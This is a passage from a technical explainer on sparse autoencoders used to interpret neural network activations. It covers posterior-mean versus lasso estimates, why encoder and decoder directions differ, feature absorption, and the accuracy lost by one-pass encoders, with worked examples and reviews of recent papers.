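The curve resembles a threshold unit's response, and the prior sets the threshold. The probability passes one half at a reading of 0.79, but would do so at 0.93 if the feature were active for only one input in a thousand. Vafaii and colleagues derive a similar threshold for BeFOND, their sparse-coding model with 0/1 features. The lower a feature's prior probability, the more evidence is needed to switch it on. The bias or threshold that an autoencoder learns for each latent can have a similar effect.

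The best linear score estimates this feature poorly. When the reading is 1, the score is only 0.15, because the same slope also applies to the 99% of inputs in which the reading is pure noise.

When features overlap, the probability that one is active depends on the other features' readings as well as its own. Suppose a second feature has the same prior as the first, their directions have an inner product of 0.8, and x is exactly the second direction. The first feature then has a reading of 0.8, which would give it a probability of 0.55 if it were the only feature. But the second feature has a reading of 1 and accounts for all of x. Comparing all four combinations of the two features gives the first a probability of 0.04 and the second a probability of 0.93. If the second feature's reading were only 0.3 and the first's were still 0.8, the first feature's probability would return to 0.55.

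When evidence for one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely, statisticians call it explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn is just as wet. The linear regression score also takes other features into account, but always with the same weights, whereas in the posterior mean the influence of one feature on another depends on x. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, for almost all dictionaries, an encoder that computes each latent from one fixed projection cannot reproduce this dependence exactly.

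Computing the posterior mean exactly requires summing over all 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive features, which is infeasible for thousands of features. BeFOND approximates it by assigning each feature a probability of being active and repeatedly updating all the probabilities. In each round, the evidence for a feature is its reading minus the other features' contributions to that reading, weighted by their current probabilities.

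### The posterior mode and the lasso

Sparse coding instead estimates the posterior mode, the single most probable code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) explain the connection in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. If x = Df + e with normal noise of variance σₑ² in every coordinate, and the prior density of f falls exponentially with ‖f‖₁, then maximising the posterior is the same as minimising the sparse-coding objective ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁. Statisticians call this problem the lasso. The prior density is proportional to exp(−λ‖f‖₁/(2σₑ²)), so λ combines the noise variance with the rarity of large activations, and choosing λ fixes neither separately.

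For one non-negative feature with reading y, the lasso estimate is

f̂ = max(y − λ/2, 0).

This is a ReLU latent with a bias of −λ/2. If all columns of D were perpendicular, a single pass through such latents would solve the lasso. When columns overlap, the estimates depend on each other, so the lasso needs an iterative method. In the three-direction example with small λ, the lasso returns (1 − λ/2, 0, 0) for the first code and (1 − λ, 1 − λ, 0) for the second. It identifies the correct active features in both cases, but the penalty makes their estimates slightly too small.

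The posterior mean and posterior mode coincide under normality but differ under a sparse prior, where the mode is often exactly zero. The mean is never zero if the feature cannot be negative and has some chance of being active. The lasso's zeros come only from picking the most probable value, not from its prior, since a feature drawn from the prior above is almost never exactly zero.

The table compares the rules on the single 0/1 feature, with prior 0.01 and noise of 0.25. The lasso threshold is the one with the smallest error.

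| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 |
| Best linear score, with a constant | 0.0085 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.43 | 0.0032 |
| Posterior mode under the 0/1 prior | 0.0028 |
| Posterior mean | 0.0022 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a threshold at all. The posterior mean is still clearly the most accurate, but it gives every inactive feature a small non-zero value, which is inconvenient for a researcher who wants a short list of active features. The mode provides such a list but is somewhat less accurate.

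### Training rewards reconstruction, not accurate scores

An autoencoder learns none of these rules exactly. It is trained to produce sparse codes and a small error in x. The training objective does not include the error in f, because the true f is unknown.

With more features than dimensions, the error in the activations can be large even when the reconstruction error is small. If D has full rank, the 16,896 activations in the GPT-2 example can be wrong in 16,128 independent ways that don't change x̂. Only the sparsity penalty and the encoder's architecture discourage such errors.

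The three-direction example shows that one estimate can reconstruct x better than another and still be further from the true code. For f = (1, 1, 0), the noise-free regression score is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which reconstructs x perfectly but has a squared distance of 1.33 from the true code. The ReLU estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a squared reconstruction error of 0.25, but its squared distance from the true code is only 0.5.

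Researchers know the true codes in synthetic data, so they can train encoders on them. O'Neill and colleagues did this in one experiment, training encoders to match the true codes by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. In another, they fixed the true dictionary and trained encoders to reconstruct x through it. Of these two objectives, only reconstruction can be used with a real language model, because its true codes are unknown.

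### What the prior assumes about neighbouring inputs

Mencattini and colleagues examined whether the prior in an autoencoder's objective is realistic for vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. The usual objective adds up one penalty per patch. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the implied prior treats the codes of different patches as independent. They adapted this argument from work by Lubana and colleagues on successive tokens in language models.

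The penalty ‖f‖₁ is a sum over the features of one code, so the prior also treats features within a patch as independent. This is like scoring a test battery with Φ = I when verbal and numerical ability are correlated. Mencattini and colleagues address only the dependence between patches. Accounting for that dependence is like using one twin's test results when scoring the other.

Neighbouring patches are not independent, since objects usually cover several of them. Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a vision model, a patch's neighbours predict its activation vector better than an equal number of random patches from the same image. They therefore wrote each code as the sum of a smooth part, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part, which should differ from it. Their autoencoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbours and the local part from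 what remains of x.

They first tested it on synthetic images with known features. They didn't generate the images from their own prior, because that would have favored their method. For each of four types of autoencoder, they compared the spatial version with the standard one in 300 matched runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the spatial version did better. F1 measures how well the latents detect the true features, counting both misses and false alarms.

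| Type | Detection of features (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 100% |

In three of the four types, the version that reconstructs x worse usually finds the true features better. Mencattini and colleagues had expected this trade-off because, when the number of active latents is limited, mixing several concepts in one latent often improves reconstruction. The JumpReLU result shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

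Besides its prior, the spatial version has the advantage that its encoder sees the neighbouring patches. To isolate the prior's effect, Mencattini and colleagues trained the same two-part encoder without the spatial terms in the loss. Adding those terms improved F1 throughout, by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the prior itself helps.

The paper also tested DINOv2's real activations, where the true features are unknown, by comparing latents with human labels of image regions. For each labelled class, it took the latent that detected the class best and divided its F1 by the F1 of a classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the spatial autoencoder raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4%. Reconstruction again got worse, mostly in fine detail that changes from patch to patch. The spatial autoencoders learned new dictionaries along with new encoders, so an unknown part of the gain comes from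 a better D rather than better estimates of f.

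## Why do encoder and decoder directions differ?

A decoder column is what a feature adds to x when it is active. An encoder row is a set of weights for estimating that feature from x while other features may be active too. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) calls the decoder column the feature's "representation" direction and the encoder row its "detection" direction. The two directions coincide if all feature directions are perpendicular, but if features overlap, an accurate encoder generally has to differ from the decoder. The two can also differ because of feature absorption, a fault in which the latent for a general property does not activate on some inputs that have the property.

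### Two overlapping directions

Take two features in a plane whose directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose an encoder projects x onto the decoder columns, so W = Dᵀ. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then x = d₁ and the projections are 1 and 0.6, so the second feature seems to be present although it isn't. If both features are active with strength 1, then x = (1.6, 0.8) and both projections are 1.6.

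Without noise, the exact encoder is the inverse of D:

D = [1, 0.6; 0, 0.8], W = D⁻¹ = [1, −0.75; 0, 1.25].

For x = (1.6, 0.8), the first row gives 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, both correct. The first row is perpendicular to d₂, so the second feature no longer affects the estimate of the first. Each row has length 1.25 and a cosine of 0.8 with its own decoder column. For two unit decoder directions with cosine c, the cosine between each row of the exact encoder and its decoder column is √(1 − c²), which is about 0.44 at c = 0.9.

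Removing interference amplifies noise. Each row of the exact encoder has an inner product of 1 with its own decoder column, so its length is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between them. Here that cosine is 0.8, so with independent noise of equal variance in both coordinates, the noise variance of the estimate is 1/0.8² = 1.56 times that of a plain projection onto the decoder column. The regression encoder balances noise against interference. If the two features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the cosine between its row and the decoder column rises from 0.80 without noise to 0.88 with a noise variance of 0.25 and 0.96 with a noise variance of 1.

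### When the regression encoder aligns with the decoder

For uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, row k of the regression encoder is d_kᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which x varies more. The row is parallel to d_k only if d_k is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying d_k by Σ doesn't change its direction. This holds for every feature if Σ is proportional to the identity. When features are correlated, row k also includes multiples of the other decoder columns, so it may not align with d_k even if Σ is proportional to the identity.

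The unevenness of Σ limits how far the two directions can diverge. If x varies κ times as much in its most variable direction as in its least variable one, the cosine for uncorrelated features is at least

2√κ / (1 + κ).

In the two-direction example without noise, κ is 4 and the cosine is 0.8, which equals this limit. A cosine of 0.5 requires a κ of at least about 14.

Having many more features than dimensions does not by itself produce low cosines. If the columns of D are random directions and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ is fairly close to a multiple of the identity. Without noise, random-matrix theory then gives a typical cosine of about √(1 − p/m), which is 0.94 for 16,384 features in 2,048 dimensions.

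Interference can also remain when encoder and decoder directions align perfectly. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the previous section, DDᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so the noise-free regression encoder is (2/3)Dᵀ and the cosine between each encoder direction and its decoder direction is 1. For f = (1, 0, 0), this encoder returns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), because no linear encoder can remove all interference when features outnumber dimensions.

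### Filters and patterns in neuroimaging

Brain researchers have met the same distinction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights that extract a signal from recordings a filter, and the signal's contribution to each recording channel a pattern. A filter corresponds to an encoder row and a pattern to a decoder column. (Neuroimagers say "decoding" for estimating a mental state from recordings, which is the encoder's job in an autoencoder.)

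In a simple example, channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because the signal is absent from channel 2. A surgeon who used large filter weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

The filter can even give the irrelevant channel the larger weight. In a second example, the averages of two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1, but noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 and almost zero for channel 2. The best linear classifier weights channel 2 twice as heavily as channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

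Haufe and colleagues derive a formula that converts filters into patterns. In the notation used here, with filters as the rows of W, it is

A = ΣWᵀ Cov(f̂)⁻¹.

The columns of A are the patterns that best reconstruct x from the estimates by least squares. Neuroimagers still use this formula. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because raw weights can be nonzero for sources that only help cancel correlated noise.

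We can check the formula directly for factor scores. Inserting Bartlett's W gives ΣWᵀ = D(Φ + J⁻¹), and Bartlett scores have covariance matrix Φ + J⁻¹, so A = D. The regression encoder gives ΣWᵀ = DΦ. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance between x and each regression score therefore equals the corresponding decoder column without applying the formula's last factor.

This simpler version is useful when there are more features than dimensions, because the covariance matrix of linear estimates then has no inverse but ΣWᵀ still exists. A researcher could multiply a latent's encoder direction by the covariance matrix of the activation vectors and compare the result with the decoder column. If the two align, linear interference removal can account for the difference between the encoder and decoder directions. A nonlinear encoder may not pass this check exactly.

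Haufe and colleagues stress that the patterns are only as correct as the decomposition that produced the estimates. If the latents combine the wrong features, applying the formula will not fix them.

### Cosines in trained autoencoders

Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. The median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, excluding very rare latents, and the distribution had a second, smaller peak near 0.75. Two random directions in that space would have a cosine of 0, give or take about 0.02.

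*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions for an autoencoder trained on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) of computer science abstracts. The two sets of directions were parallel at the start, so training moved them apart. Latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary tended to have a lower cosine, as expected if the encoder removes interference, but the correlation was weak.

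In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured published autoencoders for two larger models. For Gemma-2-9B, the layer averages were about 0.8, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were well below Gemma's at every depth.

Nanda's median is far below the 0.94 calculated above for random directions, so crowding alone is a poor explanation. A commenter on Nanda's post calculated that the cosines between decoder columns vary four times as much as those between random directions. Features in real dictionaries also differ in variance and correlate with each other. These irregularities can make Σ uneven and lower the cosine between encoder and decoder directions, even when a linear encoder works well.

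Some latents have a low cosine because they barely function. About 60% of Nanda's latents were active on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of them shared the same encoder direction, which also appeared in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Templeton, Batson and Henighan's *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* describes the latents' decoder directions as indistinguishable from random. Another comment on Nanda's post suggests that training was gradually switching these latents off. On this account, the sparsity penalty turned their encoders toward a direction that few inputs activate, and nothing gave the decoders a matching direction. This would explain the shared encoder direction, though neither Nanda nor the commenter tested it.

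### Feature absorption

Suppose "animal" adds (1, 0) to x and "dog" adds (0, 1). A text about a cat gives x = (1, 0). Dogs are animals, so a text about a dog gives x = (1, 1). The two directions are perpendicular, so the correct encoder equals the decoder. Both latents are active for the dog text, with strength 1.

A different dictionary reconstructs both texts equally well with fewer active latents. It keeps the animal column but changes the dog column to (0.71, 0.71), so the dog latent can reconstruct the dog text by itself with an activation of 1.41. For that text, the number of active latents falls from two to one, and the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1.41. The animal latent must now be active for cats and inactive for dogs. The encoder row (1, −1) meets this requirement, giving 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog.

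The dog latent has absorbed the animal direction. The other latent activates on texts about cats, horses and birds, so a researcher may label it "animal". Anyone who then uses it to find texts about animals will miss those about dogs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this problem for first-letter latents in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A latent for words beginning with S could fail to activate on a particular S word because that word's own latent already contained the "begins with S" direction.

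Absorption can also be partial. If the dog column contains a fraction a of the animal direction, before rescaling to length 1, the activations for a dog text add up to

(1 − a) + √(1 + a²).

This sum is 2 without absorption, 1.62 at a = 0.5 and 1.41 at a = 1. Because it falls throughout as a increases, a penalty on the sum of activations rewards every small step toward full absorption, while a penalty on the number of active latents rewards only the last step, when the animal latent switches off.

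*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* argues that absorption will happen whenever features occur together, and that this is common because any statement of the form "X is Y" describes such a pair. The example supports this most clearly when one feature always implies the other. If some inputs contained "dog" without "animal", x would be (0, 1), which the absorbing dictionary cannot reconstruct with non-negative activations. Absorption would then reduce the number of activations on some inputs but cause errors on others, so whether it is beneficial overall would depend on how often each kind of input occurs.

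Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute absorption and several other faults to the shared encoder. The faults became much milder when they replaced some or all of the encoder's computation with separate optimization for each input. But the shared encoder can't be the whole cause. In the dog example, sparse coding would still select the absorbing dictionary without an encoder, because that dictionary reconstructs the data equally well at a lower penalty. Sun and colleagues also found that increasing sparsity usually made the faults worse, which fits this explanation.

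### What tied weights cost and gain

Tied weights force the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder, W = Dᵀ. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used tied weights, while *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) let the two matrices differ. Tying halves the number of weights to learn and leaves only one direction per latent to interpret.

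Tying the weights also makes absorption cause reconstruction error. With tied weights, the absorbing dictionary gives a dog text an animal activation of 1 and a dog activation of 1.41, so it reconstructs x = (1, 1) as (2, 1). The correct dictionary, whose two columns are perpendicular, still reconstructs x perfectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights removes absorption in its toy models.

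Tied weights work best when features are perpendicular. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, a tied encoder returns (1.6, 1.6) for f = (1, 1), and the reconstruction is 60% too large. Training could reduce this error by learning columns closer to perpendicular than the true directions, but then the dictionary would be wrong. Tied weights rule out the encoder row required for absorption, (1, −1), but also the row required for correct estimation, (1, −0.75).

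The encoder and decoder do different jobs. Nanda took the median cosine of 0.5 between their directions as evidence for this and for leaving them untied. The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because feature absorption also lowers it.

### Can the cosine reveal absorption?

In the absorption example, both latents have an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.71. The signal in the heartbeat example from neuroimaging has the same cosine, even though its encoder works perfectly. There, the signal adds (1, 0), the heartbeat adds (1, 1), and the filter for the signal is (1, −1). The animal latent in the absorption example has the same weights, so both encoders give an estimate of zero when x = (1, 1). That estimate is right if x is a pure heartbeat, but wrong if x is a text about a dog, because a dog is also an animal.

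No statistic that uses only the encoder and decoder weights can distinguish these two cases, and adding the covariance of x does not solve the problem. If cats and dogs each occur in 5% of texts and the other texts mention no animal, multiplying the animal latent's encoder direction by Σ gives a vector whose cosine with its decoder column is 0.998, so the absorbing latent passes the check for linear interference removal.

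A high cosine doesn't guarantee a good latent either. Suppose a linear autoencoder has only one latent for two perpendicular features that are positively correlated and have equal variance. The best solution is the first principal component, with both encoder and decoder pointing along (0.71, 0.71). Their cosine is 1, but the latent mixes the two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that sparse autoencoders with fewer latents than true features merge correlated features in this way because this improves reconstruction.

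The examples give the following picture:

| Example | Cosine | Are the estimates correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions with cosine 0.6, exact encoder | 0.80 | Yes |
| Brain signal and heartbeat | 0.71 | Yes |
| Animal and dog, with absorption | 0.71 | No, the animal latent misses dogs |
| Three directions at 120 degrees, regression encoder | 1 | No, interference remains |
| One latent for two correlated features | 1 | No, the latent mixes them |

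Comparing decoder columns with each other can reveal some faults that the encoder–decoder cosine misses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that decoder columns mix features when too many or too few latents are active per input. It therefore averages the absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns. In its toy models, this average is lowest when the number of active latents matches the true number of active features. But the average describes the whole dictionary and doesn't explain a high cosine between two particular columns, which could come from absorption or from features that really do overlap.

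To detect absorption, a researcher needs to know which inputs have the general property. With labelled texts about animals, the researcher can check whether the animal latent's misses are concentrated in texts about dogs, and whether the dog latent is active on those missed texts. A very low encoder–decoder cosine can help select latents to check, but the selection will include dying latents.

### Which direction for detection, and which for intervention?

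The encoder direction, with its bias and threshold, is better for detecting a feature. The decoder direction, d_k, is the one to add or subtract when changing the feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* shows that raising an estimated activation by δ and then decoding is the same as adding δd_k to the reconstruction.

In the two-direction example, adding d₁ to x raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the first encoder row instead changes x by

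(1, −0.75) = 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂,

so it also lowers the second feature by 0.94. For the same reason that the row ignores d₂ when it estimates the first feature, it is a poor direction for changing only that feature.

Switching a latent off tests only the decoder side. Liu and Deng zeroed the activations of latents whose decoder direction promotes a group of related words as the model's next output. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the model's score for the expected word more than switching off a comparison latent with a decoder column of similar length. The result confirms what these latents do to the output but, as Liu and Deng note, not which inputs activate them.

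Liu and Deng also compared encoder directions with the model's input word vectors and decoder directions with its output word vectors. In Llama, they found many word-related latents in early layers with the first comparison and in late layers with the second. They take this as further evidence that the two directions carry different information. But Llama uses different vectors for input and output words, so a similar split could appear even if every encoder direction equalled its decoder direction. Gemma uses the same vectors for both, and the two comparisons gave similar results there.

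The choice of direction also matters when comparing latents from different autoencoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity between decoder columns and similarity between activations can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. In the dog example, the animal latent has the decoder column (1, 0) with or without absorption, but it is active for dogs only without absorption.

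Absorption also makes interventions misleading. Setting the animal latent to zero on a text about a dog changes nothing, because the latent is already zero. A researcher might conclude that the model does not use "animal" in that text. Setting the dog latent to zero removes "animal" along with "dog", so an effect that seems to come from "dog" may come from "animal".

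## How much accuracy does a one-pass encoder give up?

Using one shared encoder is faster than running sparse coding for each input but less accurate, and the loss in accuracy is called the amortization gap. In small synthetic tests, the correlation between estimated and true activations is about 0.1 lower for a one-pass encoder than for a more powerful encoder. The loss is harder to determine for trained autoencoders, because better inference cannot make up for a wrong dictionary.

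### Three measures of the gap

For one input x and a fixed dictionary D, let f* be the code that minimises the sparse-coding objective

L(f) = ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

and let f̂ be the encoder's estimate. The gap in the objective is L(f̂) − L(f*). It is never negative, because f* is the best of all codes, including those an encoder can produce. Mencattini and colleagues define a sparse autoencoder in these terms, as a solution to the sparse-coding problem that may only use codes within its encoder's range.

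The encoder can beat sparse coding when the two are compared on reconstruction error alone, or on the error in the activations, ‖f̂ − f‖².

The three directions at 120 degrees show the difference when the true code is (1, 1, 0), λ is 0.2 and activations must be non-negative.

| Code | Objective | Reconstruction error | Error in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU encoder: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
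| Sparse coding: (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| True code: (1, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse coding beats the ReLU encoder on all three measures. But an encoder that returned the true code would still have a gap of 0.04 in the objective, because the penalty makes the best-scoring code too small. Closing the gap therefore brings an encoder closer to sparse coding, but not always closer to the true code.

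### Why no one-pass encoder recovers every code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder must fail on some codes even when a better method could recover all of them. They assume more features than dimensions (m > p) and codes with up to K active features, where K is at least 2. They also assume that D has the restricted isometry property, which means it roughly preserves the length of sparse codes, so two different sparse codes never produce the same x.

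For the proof, we assume non-negative codes, no noise and a ReLU encoder without biases. With A = WD, the pre-activations are Wx = Af, and the entry Aᵢⱼ is how much one unit of feature j adds to the pre-activation of latent i.

1. Let only feature i be active, with strength 1. The pre-activations are column i of A. The encoder is right only if Aᵢᵢ = 1 and no other entry in the column is positive.
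2. Let features i and j both be active with strength 1. The pre-activation of latent i is now 1 + Aᵢⱼ, and it must again equal 1. So Aᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Since K is at least 2, every pair of features is a possible code. All off-diagonal entries of A are therefore zero, which makes A the m × m identity matrix, with rank m.
4. W has only p columns, so the rank of A = WD is at most p, which is less than m. No such encoder exists.

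The pairs are essential because, if features only occurred alone, the off-diagonal entries of A could be negative, and a low-rank matrix can satisfy that. In the three-direction example with W = Dᵀ, A has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Its rank is 2, yet the encoder recovers each feature exactly when it occurs alone and fails only on pairs.

An unbiased linear score also requires WD to be the identity. The theorem extends this requirement to ReLU encoders that must recover every code exactly.

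### Biases, JumpReLU and TopK

O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that their theorem also holds for encoders with biases. A slightly different argument covers biases and any function that acts on each latent separately, if the feature strengths vary continuously.

Suppose latent i returns g(z), where z is row i of W times x, and g contains the latent's bias and threshold. When features i and j are active with strengths t and s,

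z = Aᵢᵢt + Aᵢⱼs,

and g(z) must equal t. If Aᵢⱼ were not zero, a small change in t could be offset by a change in s that leaves z the same. The latent would then have to return two different values for the same z, which is impossible. So Aᵢⱼ = 0. Aᵢᵢ cannot be zero either, because the latent would then not respond to its own feature. A is therefore diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so it has rank m, and the contradiction returns. The argument applies to JumpReLU as well as ReLU.

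In a TopK encoder, whether a latent stays active depends on all the other pre-activations, so no such function g exists. But TopK passes on the pre-activations it keeps without changing them. Whenever features i and j are both active, the pre-activation of latent i must satisfy

Aᵢᵢt + Aᵢⱼs + bᵢ = t

for all strengths t and s. This forces Aᵢᵢ = 1, Aᵢⱼ = 0 and bᵢ = 0, and A is the identity again. TopK may find the support of more codes than separate thresholds do, but it cannot get all the strengths right.

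Vafaii and colleagues have their own impossibility result, which concerns the posterior probabilities of noisy 0/1 features. The encoders they list as covered include ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, and gated autoencoders in which the same weights determine whether a latent is active and how strongly. The list omits TopK, whose latents each depend on more than one projection of x.

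Without noise, the limit need not apply to 0/1 features. In the three-direction example with W = Dᵀ and at most two active features, the pre-activations are 1 or 0.5 for active features and zero or below for inactive ones. A latent that returns 1 for any positive pre-activation and 0 otherwise therefore recovers every such code. The theorem holds for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK because they copy the pre-activation, including interference, into the estimate.

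### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every sparse code, so it holds even if the encoder fails on only one. Suppose that in the three-direction example 99% of inputs contain one feature of strength 1 and the other 1% contain two. The theorem still applies, but the ReLU encoder is exact for 99% of inputs, and its average squared error in the activations is 0.005.

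For this reason, the result doesn't conflict with older, more favourable ones, as O'Neill and colleagues explain. The older results assume random codes and encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary. Under these conditions, a one-pass encoder finds the right support with high probability, but it can still fail on a few codes.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by Garg and colleagues that allows for some error. The number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features to keep a linear estimate within a fixed error. With a million features and 100 active at a time, a linear estimate needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery needs about 920, ignoring unknown constants. A language model with 4,096 dimensions lies in between. However, the bound applies to pre-activations, and σ then removes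 much of the interference from inactive latents. The bound doesn't give the size of the remaining error in a typical autoencoder, so that has to be measured experimentally.

### Experiments with known features

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from known dictionaries and codes, and measured accuracy with the mean correlation coefficient. They paired each true feature with a different latent to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averaged the absolute correlations over the pairs. The pairing is necessary because the order of an autoencoder's latents is arbitrary. The same measure can also be used to compare learned dictionary columns with true ones.

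Correlation ignores scale, so the gaps below reflect which features are active and how their strengths vary, but not any overall shrinkage.

The main experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. The comparison included a multilayer encoder, which puts a hidden layer between x and the latents but keeps the linear decoder.

| What the method is given | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes for training | Multilayer encoder about 0.1 above the ordinary one |
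| True dictionary | Multilayer encoder nearly 10% above the ordinary one, inference-time optimization highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding more than 10% above the other three, which are close together |

Training an encoder on the true codes is direct score regression. A psychometrician could do the same if some pupils' true abilities were known, by fitting a rule that predicts ability from test results and applying it to everyone else. Both encoders had the same examples and the same loss, so the difference of 0.1 comes from the form of the encoder. It probably underestimates the full gap, because the multilayer encoder also applies the same rule to every input and makes errors of its own. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 features active at a time, the multilayer encoder's lead grew slightly.

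Inference-time optimization was the most accurate method when it used the true dictionary, but it did no better than the autoencoder's own encoder when it used the dictionary the autoencoder had learned. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, kept its advantage. This suggests that the benefit of careful inference depends on the quality of the dictionary, though the test was small, with only 1,024 training examples.

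A variant with unequal features supports the same conclusion. O'Neill and colleagues made some features more frequent and stronger than others, as they are in language models. This made scoring easier. With known codes, the multilayer encoder's mean correlation rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8. But it also made the dictionary harder to learn, and when the methods had to learn everything, correlations fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

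The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up. The paper describes the true activations as draws from a standard normal distribution, which would make half of them negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output negative values. Even a latent that returned every positive activation exactly, and zero otherwise, would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. If the codes were signed, some of the encoders' error comes from this restriction, not from amortization. The restriction would affect the ordinary and the multilayer encoder equally.

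The sparse coding was also far from the best available. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced their gradient-based version with a standard lasso solver, the codes and the dictionary both became much more accurate. Adding biases to the ordinary autoencoder made no significant difference, as expected from the proof. All the main tests used uncorrelated features with a constant number active, so they don't show how large the gap is for realistic data.

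### Interpretability in GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then compared three methods on activation vectors from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small: an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, an autoencoder with a multilayer encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm, a form of sparse coding that took 100 steps for each batch. Each method learned 16,896 latents from 406 million tokens of web text.

| Method | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Active latents per input | Dead latents | Median F1 |
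|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The count for sparse coding treats values below 0.00001 as zero. The F1 scores measure how well a short description predicts a latent's behaviour. For each of 500 random latents per method, GPT-4o received the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output words the latent made more or less likely, then wrote a description. A second copy used the description to predict which of at least ten new examples activated the latent.

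The multilayer encoder reconstructed better with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to describe. Sparse coding's latents were no easier to describe than the ordinary autoencoder's. O'Neill and colleagues think the sparse coding was poorly tuned and say the multilayer encoder's lead still needs an explanation. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the test does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

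O'Neill and colleagues point out that the score is based only on a latent's strongest activations, and the latent may respond to other things when it is weakly active. The score also rewards narrow latents. One latent of the ordinary autoencoder got a perfect score for the word "first" in "first come, first served", which is easy to describe but not very informative about the model. For the significance test, the paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the methods, but with 1,500 scores it cannot exceed 1,499. Either the test used other data or the figure is wrong. The difference in medians is large enough to matter in either case.

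Better sparse inference doesn't necessarily make latents more interpretable, because it only finds better solutions to the sparse-coding objective, which feature absorption also improves. *A is for Absorption* also finds signs of partial absorption in TopK autoencoders.

Bricken and colleagues raised the opposite worry in 2023, that a powerful encoder might find features that the language model itself never uses. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many nonlinear layers produce a model's activation vectors, so restricting the encoder to a single layer seems too strict. They also take the high F1 scores as evidence that complex encoders do not make features less interpretable. But F1 measures only whether a latent is easy to describe. Testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing the activation along the decoder direction and observing the effect on the output.

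### Keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder

A standard algorithm for inference-time optimization is ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding). Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, describe it as two alternating steps. A gradient step reduces the reconstruction error, and a shrinkage step subtracts a constant from each activation and sets small ones to zero. For non-negative codes and the objective above, one round replaces f with

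max(f + sDᵀ(x − Df) − sλ/2, 0),

where s is the step size. FISTA, a faster version, adds momentum from earlier rounds.

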